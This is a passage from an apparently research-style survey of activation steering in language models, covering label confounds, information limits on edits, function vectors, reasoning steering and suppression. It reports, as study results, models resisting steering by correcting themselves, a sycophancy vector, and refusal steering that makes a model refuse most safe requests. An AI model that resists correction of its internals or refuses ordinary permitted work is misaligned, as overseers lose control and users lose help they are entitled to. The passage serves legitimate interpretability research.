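The numbers are changes in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the original letters, the two explanations make the same prediction and steering appears to work very well. With any other assignment, the vectors' effect mostly follows the letter rather than the answer's meaning. The vectors seem to carry some meaning too, because when all three letters change places, the values in the last column are less negative than the −1.5 or so that a pure letter preference should give if the uninvolved letter stays midway between the other two.

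Depth matters, as the logit formula suggests. Halfway through the network, at matched vector length, the preference for the letter was slightly weaker than the preference for the meaning, but at three quarters of the depth it was clearly stronger. When Gao and colleagues computed the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. They also isolated the part of the vector to which the letter logits are most sensitive. This part made up 15% of the squared length but produced 96% of the letter effect.

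The confound does not always appear. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning in a version of the test that also varied the letters and the order of the rows, and on questions about whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning in aggregate under all five reassignments. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues steered middle layers for that dataset and later layers for the other two.

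Published vectors for three behaviours also gave different results in multiple-choice and open-ended tests on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for the refusing option in A/B questions but had no detectable effect on refusal in free text. The vector for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, had the reverse pattern, and the hallucination vector worked in both tests.

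The choice of examples can introduce labels into a vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that succeeded on contradictory sentence pairs by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment". Subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes therefore yields the difference between the two labels, whether or not it captures any reasoning. Vectors can also steer answer position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes one built to move a model from one answer position to another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeats every experiment with seven kinds of label, including letters, numerals, number words and a pair of symbols, to guard against label effects.

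A change of posture can also pass for a change of content. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that the text leaves open, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Its bias score for these questions has the form

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (share of answers that follow the stereotype, rescaled)

On these questions, 1 − accuracy is the rate at which the model answers instead of declining. Steering that makes a model decline more often therefore lowers this score, even if the answers it still gives are as stereotyped as before. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) identifies this problem in evaluations of steering.

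### A vector for correctness that backs the favourite

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing posture against content. They define an answer's mass, m(a), as the total probability of all outputs that express it. On two multiple-choice datasets, BBQ and SafetyBench, they built a correctness vector by averaging the difference between Gemma-3-4B's activations after a correct answer and after a wrong one.

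Adding the vector strengthened whichever answer was already more likely. The correct answer gained more than the wrong one on questions where it started with more probability mass, and the same vector raised the wrong answer more on questions where that answer started with more.

The simplest edit with this property multiplies the log-odds between two answers a and b by a constant greater than 1:

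log [m′(a) / m′(b)] = (1 + k) log [m(a) / m(b)]

With k = 1, an answer that was twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely as its rival, whether or not it is correct. The ranking of the answers never changes, so the edit can't correct a mistake. Yu and colleagues predict only which answer gains more, and real steering need not follow this formula. But any vector that behaves this way will seem to promote truth on questions the model mostly gets right.

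This vector controls posture, as defined above, because one setting makes the model more committed to whichever option it favours, and that option differs between questions. The evidence comes from a single small model that had to choose from listed options, so a missing answer could never have appeared.

### How to recognise a posture feature

A convincing test would fix one setting of a feature in advance and apply it to many new questions. The model's treatment of its sources should shift the same way on most of these questions, while its answers still vary with the documents and with what the model remembers. The shift should persist when the labels, wording and order change, and a random vector of the same size should not reproduce it.

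*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports an experiment that meets several of these conditions. A Qwen model answered 100 questions from two documents, and each question appeared twice with the documents in opposite orders. Without steering, the model followed the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% of the cases in which the model picked a side, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random vectors left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. A preference for whatever comes last could have produced this effect, but an edit that favoured particular answers could not, because each answer would have matched the second document in one order and the first in the other. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where steering changed the chosen source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random vector.

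Another useful check is to change the format of the prompt. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from prompts with and without a source's endorsement of an answer. Removing that direction made models go along with endorsed wrong answers about 20–31 percentage points less often, including when the endorsement appeared in a system message or a retrieved document.

### Where the division blurs

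Some features meet the definition of posture but still have a subject. A feature that makes a model answer in German would change every answer, but to a different word each time. Similarly, some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku promote naming a capital, while other parts of the computation determine which capital. Hoang and colleagues treat translation as a mixed case because the model has to follow the prompt's pattern and recall the foreign word from its weights.

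Declining to answer is hard to classify as either posture or content. "I don't know" is a way of treating a question, but it is also a fixed phrase, and a vector that merely promotes its first few tokens would look like an abstention feature. Asking for answers in another language, or asking the model to decline in unusual words, would help distinguish such a vector from a real abstention feature.

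A feature's role can also change with the strength of the edit, so a label that describes what it does at ordinary values may not predict what it does outside them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen3-1.7B questions such as whether it was sentient, and 87.5% of its responses included a disclaimer about being an AI. Amplifying the feature labelled AI self-disclaimer lowered this rate rather than raising it, to 34.4% at one strength and to zero at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the model often wrote about its own deep contemplation instead, though only 12 of 96 responses were free of heavy repetition. Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the model referred to itself as "we" in every response, usually in fluent text.

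Strong posture edits can also spoil the content. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes one direction that makes a model obey the system prompt over the user, or the reverse, depending on its sign. At high steering strength, one response passed the automatic instruction-following check but no longer answered the question.

Milder edits may affect answers by changing the model's reasoning. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), steering lowered a response's score for depth of reasoning from 2 to 0. In another, the steered text made a similar claim but included no named sources or other evidence. When a model has to work out its answer in writing, an edit that shortens its reasoning can change the answer without altering any fact stored in the weights.

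## Where the content of a steered answer comes from

A steered model's output depends on its prompt, its weights and the edit to its activations. Random sampling also affects the output but carries no information about which answer is right. If the prompt and weights don't determine the answer, the model can give the correct one reliably only if the edit supplies the missing information. How much information an edit can supply depends on the method used to choose it.

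### Counting the bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose an experimenter steers with one feature from a dictionary of 16,384, at one of 16 strengths, and keeps that setting for a whole test. There are 2¹⁴ × 2⁴ = 2¹⁸ possible edits, so the choice supplies at most 18 bits. Let A be the correct answers, Y the model's outputs, X the prompts, θ the weights and E the edit. Then

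I(A; Y | X, θ) ≤ H(E) ≤ log₂(number of possible edits)

The left side is the information the outputs give about the correct answers beyond what the prompts and weights already determine. H(E) is the entropy of the edit, the information needed to specify which edit the experimenter chose.

Suppose a model knows the names of the 50 US states and the 50 capitals but not which capital belongs to which state. There are 50! ways to match them, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so identifying the right one takes log₂(50!) ≈ 214 bits, more than an 18-bit choice can supply.

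Trying every edit and checking the results against the answer key would not help much. Each edit produces one list of 50 answers. If all matchings are equally likely, the chance that a given list has k or more capitals right is at most 1/k!. The chance that any of the 262,144 edits gets ten or more right is therefore at most 262,144/10!, or about 7%.

The argument depends mainly on using the same edit for every question. Naming one capital out of 50 takes only 5.6 bits, and an experimenter who picks a new edit for each state can supply more than enough information through that choice. In the swaps between capitals on Gemma-2-2B, the experimenters chose features for each target.

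The argument also assumes that nobody used the answers to build the available edits. A steering vector has thousands of coordinates, so one computed from examples that include the test questions and their answers could carry some of those answers. It can't contain more about the answers than the examples did, which is a good reason to test it on facts that weren't used to build it.

Finally, the prompts and weights must leave the answers undetermined. If the model gets 45 of the capitals right and can't match the last five, the missing information is only log₂(5!) ≈ 6.9 bits, which is within the budget. There may still be no feature that makes the right correction, because the inequality gives only an upper limit, which steering may not reach.

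Clamping is not a way around the limit, because a fixed rule computes the size of each change from the prompt and the weights.

### Vectors that carry the answer

The limit is 18 bits because the edit is chosen from a fixed list. A vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 32,768 bits, and training all of its coordinates can use part of that capacity.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single vector can hold. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, where the model would normally receive a token's starting vector. Keeping the model's weights frozen, they trained a separate vector for each text until the model could predict that text token by token. Llama-3.1-8B recovered book passages of 1,568 tokens from a single vector with more than 99% accuracy.

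| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Longest text recovered (tokens) | Extra tokens right, on average | Information supplied by the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The tests used recent fan fiction to rule out memorisation, since it could not have been in the model's training data. With random words, the recoverable text is half as long, but the vector supplies nearly the same number of bits. This is because the model can predict much of ordinary prose by itself, while nearly all the information in a sequence of random words has to come from the vector.

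These vectors supplied more than 4,500 bits, over 20 times what is needed to match states to their capitals. A vector can therefore put missing content into a model. But training compared the model's predictions with the text it was meant to produce, so the experimenters supplied every word.

The result has limits as a model for steering. Kuratov and colleagues trained an input vector, while most steering adds a vector partway through the network. They also gave the model the true preceding tokens when measuring accuracy, so one mistake could not affect later predictions. A model that can recite a list of capitals from a vector may also be unable to look up a single capital when asked.

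In the invented example, someone could train a vector until the model answered "Decca" for the record. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. But whoever trained the vector would already have to know the answer, and the vector would probably produce "Decca" for other records too.

Writing a fact into the weights avoids that last problem, because the change can depend on the question. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers give the model an association it lacks by writing it into a spare component. The component's key determines when it responds, and its value is what it then contributes. The researchers read both from the model's existing parameters.

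So the model may already represent both the record and Decca without connecting them. The missing fact is which two representations to connect, and the experimenter supplies it. For the 50 states, those choices would add up to the same 214 bits.

### Changing an ingredient

An edit can also supply one part of a problem and leave the model to compute the answer. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and language tasks.

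They assumed that the model represents an input as a set of items, each paired with a position. In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" goes with the position of subject. Their method, DISCOVER, learns a vector fᵢ for every item and a vector rᵢ for every position, along with a matrix W and a constant b, so that the formula

W (Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

comes as close as possible to the model's own vector. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which keeps "cats as subject" distinct from "cats as object". Because the formula is a sum, an experimenter can take out one pair and put in another:

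x′ = x − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

The researchers gave GPT-OSS the problem −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. They then replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the model, leaving the prompt unchanged, which should have changed the answer to −34. Edits of this type had the intended effect 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

GPT-OSS must have calculated −34 itself, because the edit can't have contained it. Swapping 3 for 8 in a given position adds the same vectors whatever the other numbers are, while the right answer depends on all of them.

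In tests on Python code, changing an element of a list worked in 99 of 100 cases, and changing which function the code called worked in 95. The researchers could also move an item to a new position. For example, they turned "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists. Edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time.

These edits were much more extensive than typical steering. Each token's vector also carries traces of earlier tokens, so McCoy and colleagues changed every affected vector at every layer. Editing only the token in question worked almost as well for replacing an item, but much less well for moving one. Edits that followed word order and ignored sentence structure did badly, which suggests that the successful edits did more than move words to different positions.

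The prompt contained everything these tasks needed except the change the researchers made. For a question such as "Which label released this record?", the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models.

The researchers there use a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary it gives a direction at each layer, the one that on average, over a thousand prompts, most directly raises the chance that the model will say that token now or later. To exchange a concept s for another concept t, they take the two directions as the columns of a matrix V, read how much of each the activation h contains, and swap the amounts:

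c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two amounts in c, and σ swaps them. Everything in h outside those two directions is unchanged.

In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, with the new concept drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the matching answer the top one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

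The researchers tested whether the direction for "ant" contains a little of "6", which would let the swap deliver the answer directly. They swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. If "ant" worked through a hidden "6", both should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then recalling how many legs it has.

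They also reused a single swap on different questions. When China replaced France, the model had to name China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and number words, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The same edit can thus produce several right answers, because the prompt specifies the relation and the weights contain the facts.

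Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the edit. The edit worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may count with other representations, or the directions for number words may poorly match the directions it uses.

A swap also affects only the computations that use what it changed. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, answers that required naming or reasoning about the language nearly always changed to match the swap, while continuation was largely unaffected.

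In all these cases, the edit specified a concept that the model had already learned facts about. Replacing "spider" with an animal whose number of legs the model had never learned would presumably produce a guess.

### Starting a procedure

An edit can contain even less of the answer if it specifies only what to do with the question. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a model responds to the next word with its opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact vector representing the task, and that adding this vector to other prompts makes the model perform the task there.

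To find the heads, they first averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then scrambled the examples so that the task was no longer clear, put one head's average output back, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs ā of the most influential heads:

v_t = Σ_{heads in the set} ā_t

For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the set had ten heads. Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The results below are averages over six tasks, including opposites, French translations and country capitals.

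| Model | Question with no examples | Question with scrambled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5→57.5% | 39.1→90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7→57.1% | 32.5→90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2→83.8% | 52.3→96.5% |

The vector for capitals is the same for every country, but the model gives a different capital for each one. This doesn't violate the information limit, because the weights already store which capital belongs to which country. The edit only has to pick out the task, which takes a little over 5 bits for the study's 40 or so tasks.

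The test used only questions the model had already answered correctly when it saw ten examples, so the model held all of the answers. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they also include the questions it got wrong. To show that a function vector can supply a missing answer, they would need a score on those questions alone that is better than a model could get by guessing.

Function vectors largely stopped working when added near the end of the network, so they probably do more than make the names of capitals more likely. Todd and colleagues also found that the output words a vector promotes most are not enough to reconstruct its effect.

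*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method from examples to other ways of specifying a task. There too, the researchers choose the heads and compute the averages from prompts on which the model succeeds. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its researchers had not yet got function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples.

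### Steering a model to reason

A model sometimes gets a question wrong only because it answers without working through the steps. Steering it to write out the steps can then lead it to the right answer, even though the edit to its activations contains no part of the solution.

*Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes a fixed direction associated with explicit thinking in three models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase. With that phase switched off, steering along the direction raised accuracy per unit of strength by 0.147 on Qwen3-8B, 0.133 on Qwen3-4B and 0.215 on MiniCPM4.1-8B. Steering the other way lowered accuracy. At the stronger of two settings, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 17.8% to 11.1% and its responses became about a quarter shorter.

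The same steering direction was used for every question, so it could not have contained their answers. The extra correct answers must have come from how the models worked on the question, most likely because they wrote out more reasoning. The closed-book test for held answers should therefore allow as much reasoning as the steered model uses, since a model that fails when it replies immediately may still hold the answer if it can derive it in a few written steps.

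Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, got Gemma 2 models to solve maths problems step by step by steering a single SAE feature. Constant steering tended to make them repeat one word, so the strength decreased as the model wrote:

α_t = α (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here t counts the tokens written so far, and ω and k set how fast the steering strength falls. For the smaller model, the strength began at 600 and fell to about 1 within nine tokens. The model therefore wrote most of its solution with almost no direct steering, though attention could still carry over effects from the first few tokens.

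Xie compares the feature to a guiding token added to the prompt, and the two supply similar amounts of information. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so one extra token supplies at most 18 bits, about the same as choosing one of 16,384 features and one of 16 strengths. That can be enough to get a model to start working, but it is too little to convey the solutions to a whole set of maths problems.

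In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce what reasoning training adds to a model. They compared base models with the "thinking" models made from them by this training. For each pair, they trained 5 to 15 steering vectors for the base model, each meant to start one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier point.

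The base model then wrote the solution while the thinking model also predicted each next token. The researchers steered the base model only when the two predictions differed, using the thinking model's activations to choose which vector to add. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed on three sets of maths problems.

For four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average and changed only about 5–12% of tokens. For four others trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, it recovered 11% on average. For a model trained both ways, it recovered about 20%.

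Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones that steering the base model can't bring out. This distinction resembles the one between answers a model holds and answers it lacks, but applies to skills. The conclusion assumes that the vectors, rather than some other difference between the training methods, explain the gap. The reinforcement-learning pair recovered more than the imitation pair of the same size at both 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, which supports the conclusion.

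However, the thinking model read each problem and selected the steering as the solution developed, rather than applying one fixed edit. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, steering 5–12% of them means 50 to 120 choices. If each choice is among 15 vectors, together they can carry up to about 200 to 470 bits, not counting the information in their timing, while a three-digit answer takes about 10 bits.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the vectors are too few, and used too rarely, for the combined model to have succeeded by memorising outputs. This is convincing for the vectors themselves, but it doesn't rule out help from the thinking model, which may detect, for instance, that the last line contains an error and should be checked now. The base model still had to find the error and correct it.

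The effect of a steering vector can depend heavily on the model's weights. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector for backtracking, the habit of stopping to reconsider a step, computed from a base model's activations. The vector reliably made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model, which had not learned to respond to it that way.

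This seems to conflict with the claim that base models already have such abilities. One possible reason is that Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to change what the base model writes, while the backtracking vector came from observed activations. A direction can be present in a model's activations without its later layers using it.

### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always puts a model in a state that no prompt can produce. One might hope that such a state gives access to something new.

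Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so at any one layer they lead to a countable set of isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves the model from one of these points to somewhere else, and hitting another of them exactly would be a remarkable coincidence. To make this precise, Mishra and colleagues take the squared distance between the steered state and the state from some other prompt:

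g(θ) = ‖(steered state) − (state from the other prompt)‖²

The function g is real-analytic in the weights θ, which is a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The researchers show that it is not zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero for randomly initialised weights. They use earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the result to models after a finite amount of training.

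The proof also covers vectors computed as a difference of averages, even though these depend on the weights. If someone designs a vector to make the two states match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested three models of up to about 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. The algorithm recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they forced it to choose the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt. The steered activations therefore didn't match those of any real text, but they were usually still closest to those of the question the model had read.

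The theorem covers only exact equality. A steered state may lie very close to one that a prompt produces, and the researchers leave that question for later work. They also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take fewer values than there are 2,000-token prompts, so on a real machine some prompts must share a state. It is unknown whether any prompt shares a state with a steered run. Mishra and colleagues did find that their experimental results held for a model rounded to 4 bits.

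A state can be new without containing any new information about the question. Adding a random vector to the activations will almost surely produce a state that no prompt can reach, but the vector is unrelated to the record, so it adds no information about who released it. Adding the sentence "Decca released this record" to the prompt produces an ordinary, reachable state that contains the answer. The information limit applies in both cases because the state depends only on the prompt, the weights and the edit.

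The theorem leaves open whether steering could bring out a fact that is stored in the weights but that no prompt elicits. A good test would use the questions on which Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified the true answer, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The steering vector would have to be computed from other questions and stay fixed throughout the test. If it produced the right answers more often than random vectors of the same length, those answers must have been stored in the weights.

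## Where suppression fails or the asymmetry reverses

In a long response, keeping a word out altogether can be harder than getting one in somewhere. Steering leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, so whatever produced a suppressed answer may produce it again. Suppose a model steered away from "Columbia" still has a 5% chance of writing the word in any one sentence. If the sentences are independent, a 20-sentence answer will avoid the word only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

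### Compensation inside the network

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recovery that shows in the text from silent recovery inside the network, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the "hydra effect", in which later layers compensate when one layer is ablated. If the ablated layer contributed c to an answer's logit and the later layers add r in response, the logit falls by only c − r. Measuring c in the intact model therefore overestimates how much the ablation will suppress the answer.

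Something similar can happen even if no later layer responds, because the network rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4, which gives it a length of 5. Ablating the shorter vector leaves a length of 4, so after rescaling, the remaining vector is 25% larger than it would have been without the ablation. If that vector also supports the answer, its support grows by the same proportion.

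Self-repair might explain why "Johannes" came back within two tokens in the painting swap on Gemma-2-2B, but the edit could also have missed part of the circuit. Comparing how much each later layer contributes to the old answer with and without the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

### Models that notice they are off topic

McKenzie and colleagues studied visible recovery by steering five models off topic. They used 38 prompts that asked for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated SAE feature at every token the model wrote. For each feature, they looked for a steering strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the responses and marked each place where the steered model explicitly started again, with words like "Wait, that's not right".

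When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of all responses its last attempt was better than its first. Such improvement occurred in less than 1% of responses from the four smaller models (2 to 27 billion parameters). Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. In one example, steering with a feature for body positions made the 70B model explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though it included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

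Model size may not explain the difference, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The researchers also chose the 70B model's steering layer partly because it gave clearer recoveries. The count misses cases where a model returned to the subject without comment. A second automatic judge, meant to catch these cases, was unreliable. It gave its top-rated responses an average of 8.2 out of 10 for recovery, while a person gave them 3.3.

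A prefilling control tested whether the model has to detect the disturbance in its activations to correct itself. An unsteered copy of the model continued from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses. It corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. On the same prompts, the steered model corrected itself in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. So reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make the model correct itself, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less likely to succeed.

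Continued steering does not always pull the model off topic again after a correction. To find out why, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance score. Text with no on-topic opening scored 8.7, text that followed a clean on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text that models wrote after correcting themselves scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic words explain about half of the improvement. But the corrected text came from 447 episodes of recovery, which the study defines as responses whose last attempt was better than the first. If that definition applied here, the researchers selected only the corrected text for its success, which would account for some of the remaining half.

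Some of the model's features contribute to the restarts. When the researchers ablated 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched answers, successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity left the rate at 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. About half of the 26 features were equally active or less active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so the 26 are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

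Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

These edits added a topic rather than targeting an answer, so we can't assume the same rates for a model steered away from a document. Such a model would still have "Columbia" in its prompt after writing "Decca", and might correct itself. However, McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. One of their examples is a feature about politely rejecting a request, which is close to what this account calls posture. Posture edits may therefore provoke fewer restarts than a sudden digression about body positions.

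### Forgetting the opening of a novel

Suppressing memorised text looks like an easy case, since any other text counts as success. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. They measured how much of each true opening the model reproduced:

overlap = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the true opening)

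In each of 100 runs, Suri and colleagues added a randomly chosen SAE feature at a random strength between −100 and 100, at layer 9, 20 or 31. They measured overlap between texts by common subsequences, which are series of elements that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average overlap dropped markedly at all three layers once the strength passed 50 in either direction. No particular feature stood out, and they conclude that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces memorised recall.

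Other studies would use these edits as random controls. This experiment had no targeted edit to compare them with, so it shows that recall is fragile but not that steering can remove it selectively. The edits were also very strong. By the paper's formula, a strength of 50 adds 50 times the feature's highest observed activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues mostly stayed within 10 times.

Steering made the model's writing worse. When the model paraphrased 50 sentences, its METEOR score, which measures agreement with reference wordings, fell from 33.6 without steering to 21.9 with steering at layer 31, 17.6 at layer 20 and 13.9 at layer 9. The perplexity of steered text averaged 1.9 times that of unsteered text. If these averages cover the whole range of steering strengths, about half the runs behind them were too weak to reduce recall much, and the damage at effective strengths is probably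 greater.

Edits to late layers harmed reasoning less. Edits at layer 31 left scores on tests of logic, dates and general knowledge close to normal, while strong edits at layer 9 cut some scores almost to zero.

When prompted for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, steered models introduced a "Mr. and Mrs. Dumbleton", described a chilly morning in San Francisco, or produced unintelligible text. Someone who only wants to avoid reproducing copyrighted text might accept the first two. But if the aim is a model that declines to quote the book and can still discuss it accurately, low overlap with the original text is not enough to show that steering worked.

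### The price of a refusal

Steering a model to refuse also suppresses an answer, but it does so by turning a feature up. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected the features active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested which ones increased refusals of other unsafe requests, and clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12.

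| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
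| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly every unsafe request but got more than half of its mathematics answers wrong. The researchers found no refusals among its answers to the three benchmarks, so its errors there were wrong answers rather than refusals. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other, the kind of label preference that Gao and colleagues found in their steering vectors.

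Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower the benchmark scores even more than steering towards refusal did, and in one response the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal cut its MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

Changing a model's posture can damage its use of facts it already has, but how much depends on the edit. In Dixon and colleagues' experiments, some edits against toxic language barely affected the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues held one feature high on every prompt, safe or not. They suggest doing this only when a separate classifier is uncertain about a request, which would leave most ordinary questions unaffected.

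### Promoting useful units

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, report that promoting useful parts of an activation works better than suppressing unhelpful ones. Their method works on single coordinates. When a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W, the result is a sum in which each coordinate scales one column of the matrix:

Wx = Σᵢ xᵢ W₍ᵢ₎

They call each column an atomic unit. To find useful units, they ran the model on pairs of texts that combined a question with a right or a wrong answer. Let rᵢ⁺ be the share of pairs in which coordinate i was higher for the right answer, and rᵢ⁻ the share in which it was lower. The researchers selected at most 100 units for which one of these shares was close to 1, then changed each coordinate to

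xᵢ′ = (1 + γᵢ) xᵢ

where γᵢ = αrᵢ⁺ if rᵢ⁺ is the larger share and γᵢ = −αrᵢ⁻ otherwise. For the suppression test they took the units with the *lowest* scores and scaled them down. The results below are for LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

| Test | No steering | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| COPA (which of two causes or effects is more plausible) | 70.8% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
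| WinoGrande (which of two words fits a sentence) | 50.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |

On COPA, promotion led to 56 more correct answers out of 500 than suppression did. On WinoGrande, the difference was only two questions out of 1,267.

All three tests have two possible answers. COPA and WinoGrande questions normally list both, so the right one is already in the prompt. If the model chooses between just these two, its probability of being right is

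P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_wrong − z_right))

When only two answers are compared, as on COPA, raising the right answer's logit has exactly the same effect as lowering the wrong one's by the same amount. The right answer no longer has to outrank a whole vocabulary, which is the main disadvantage of installing an answer. Promotion's success on COPA is therefore consistent with the difficulty of supplying a missing answer.

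This still doesn't explain why promotion beat suppression. The most likely reason is the choice of units. A unit with a low score behaves much the same for right and wrong answers, so scaling it down should do little to separate them. A test of suppression would scale down units that are more active for wrong answers, and the "promotion" method already does that, because γᵢ is negative where rᵢ⁻ is larger. With rᵢ⁻ = 0.9 and α = 20, the lowest strength the paper lists for COPA, the edit multiplies the coordinate by −17. So the table compares relevant units, pushed in either direction, with irrelevant ones.

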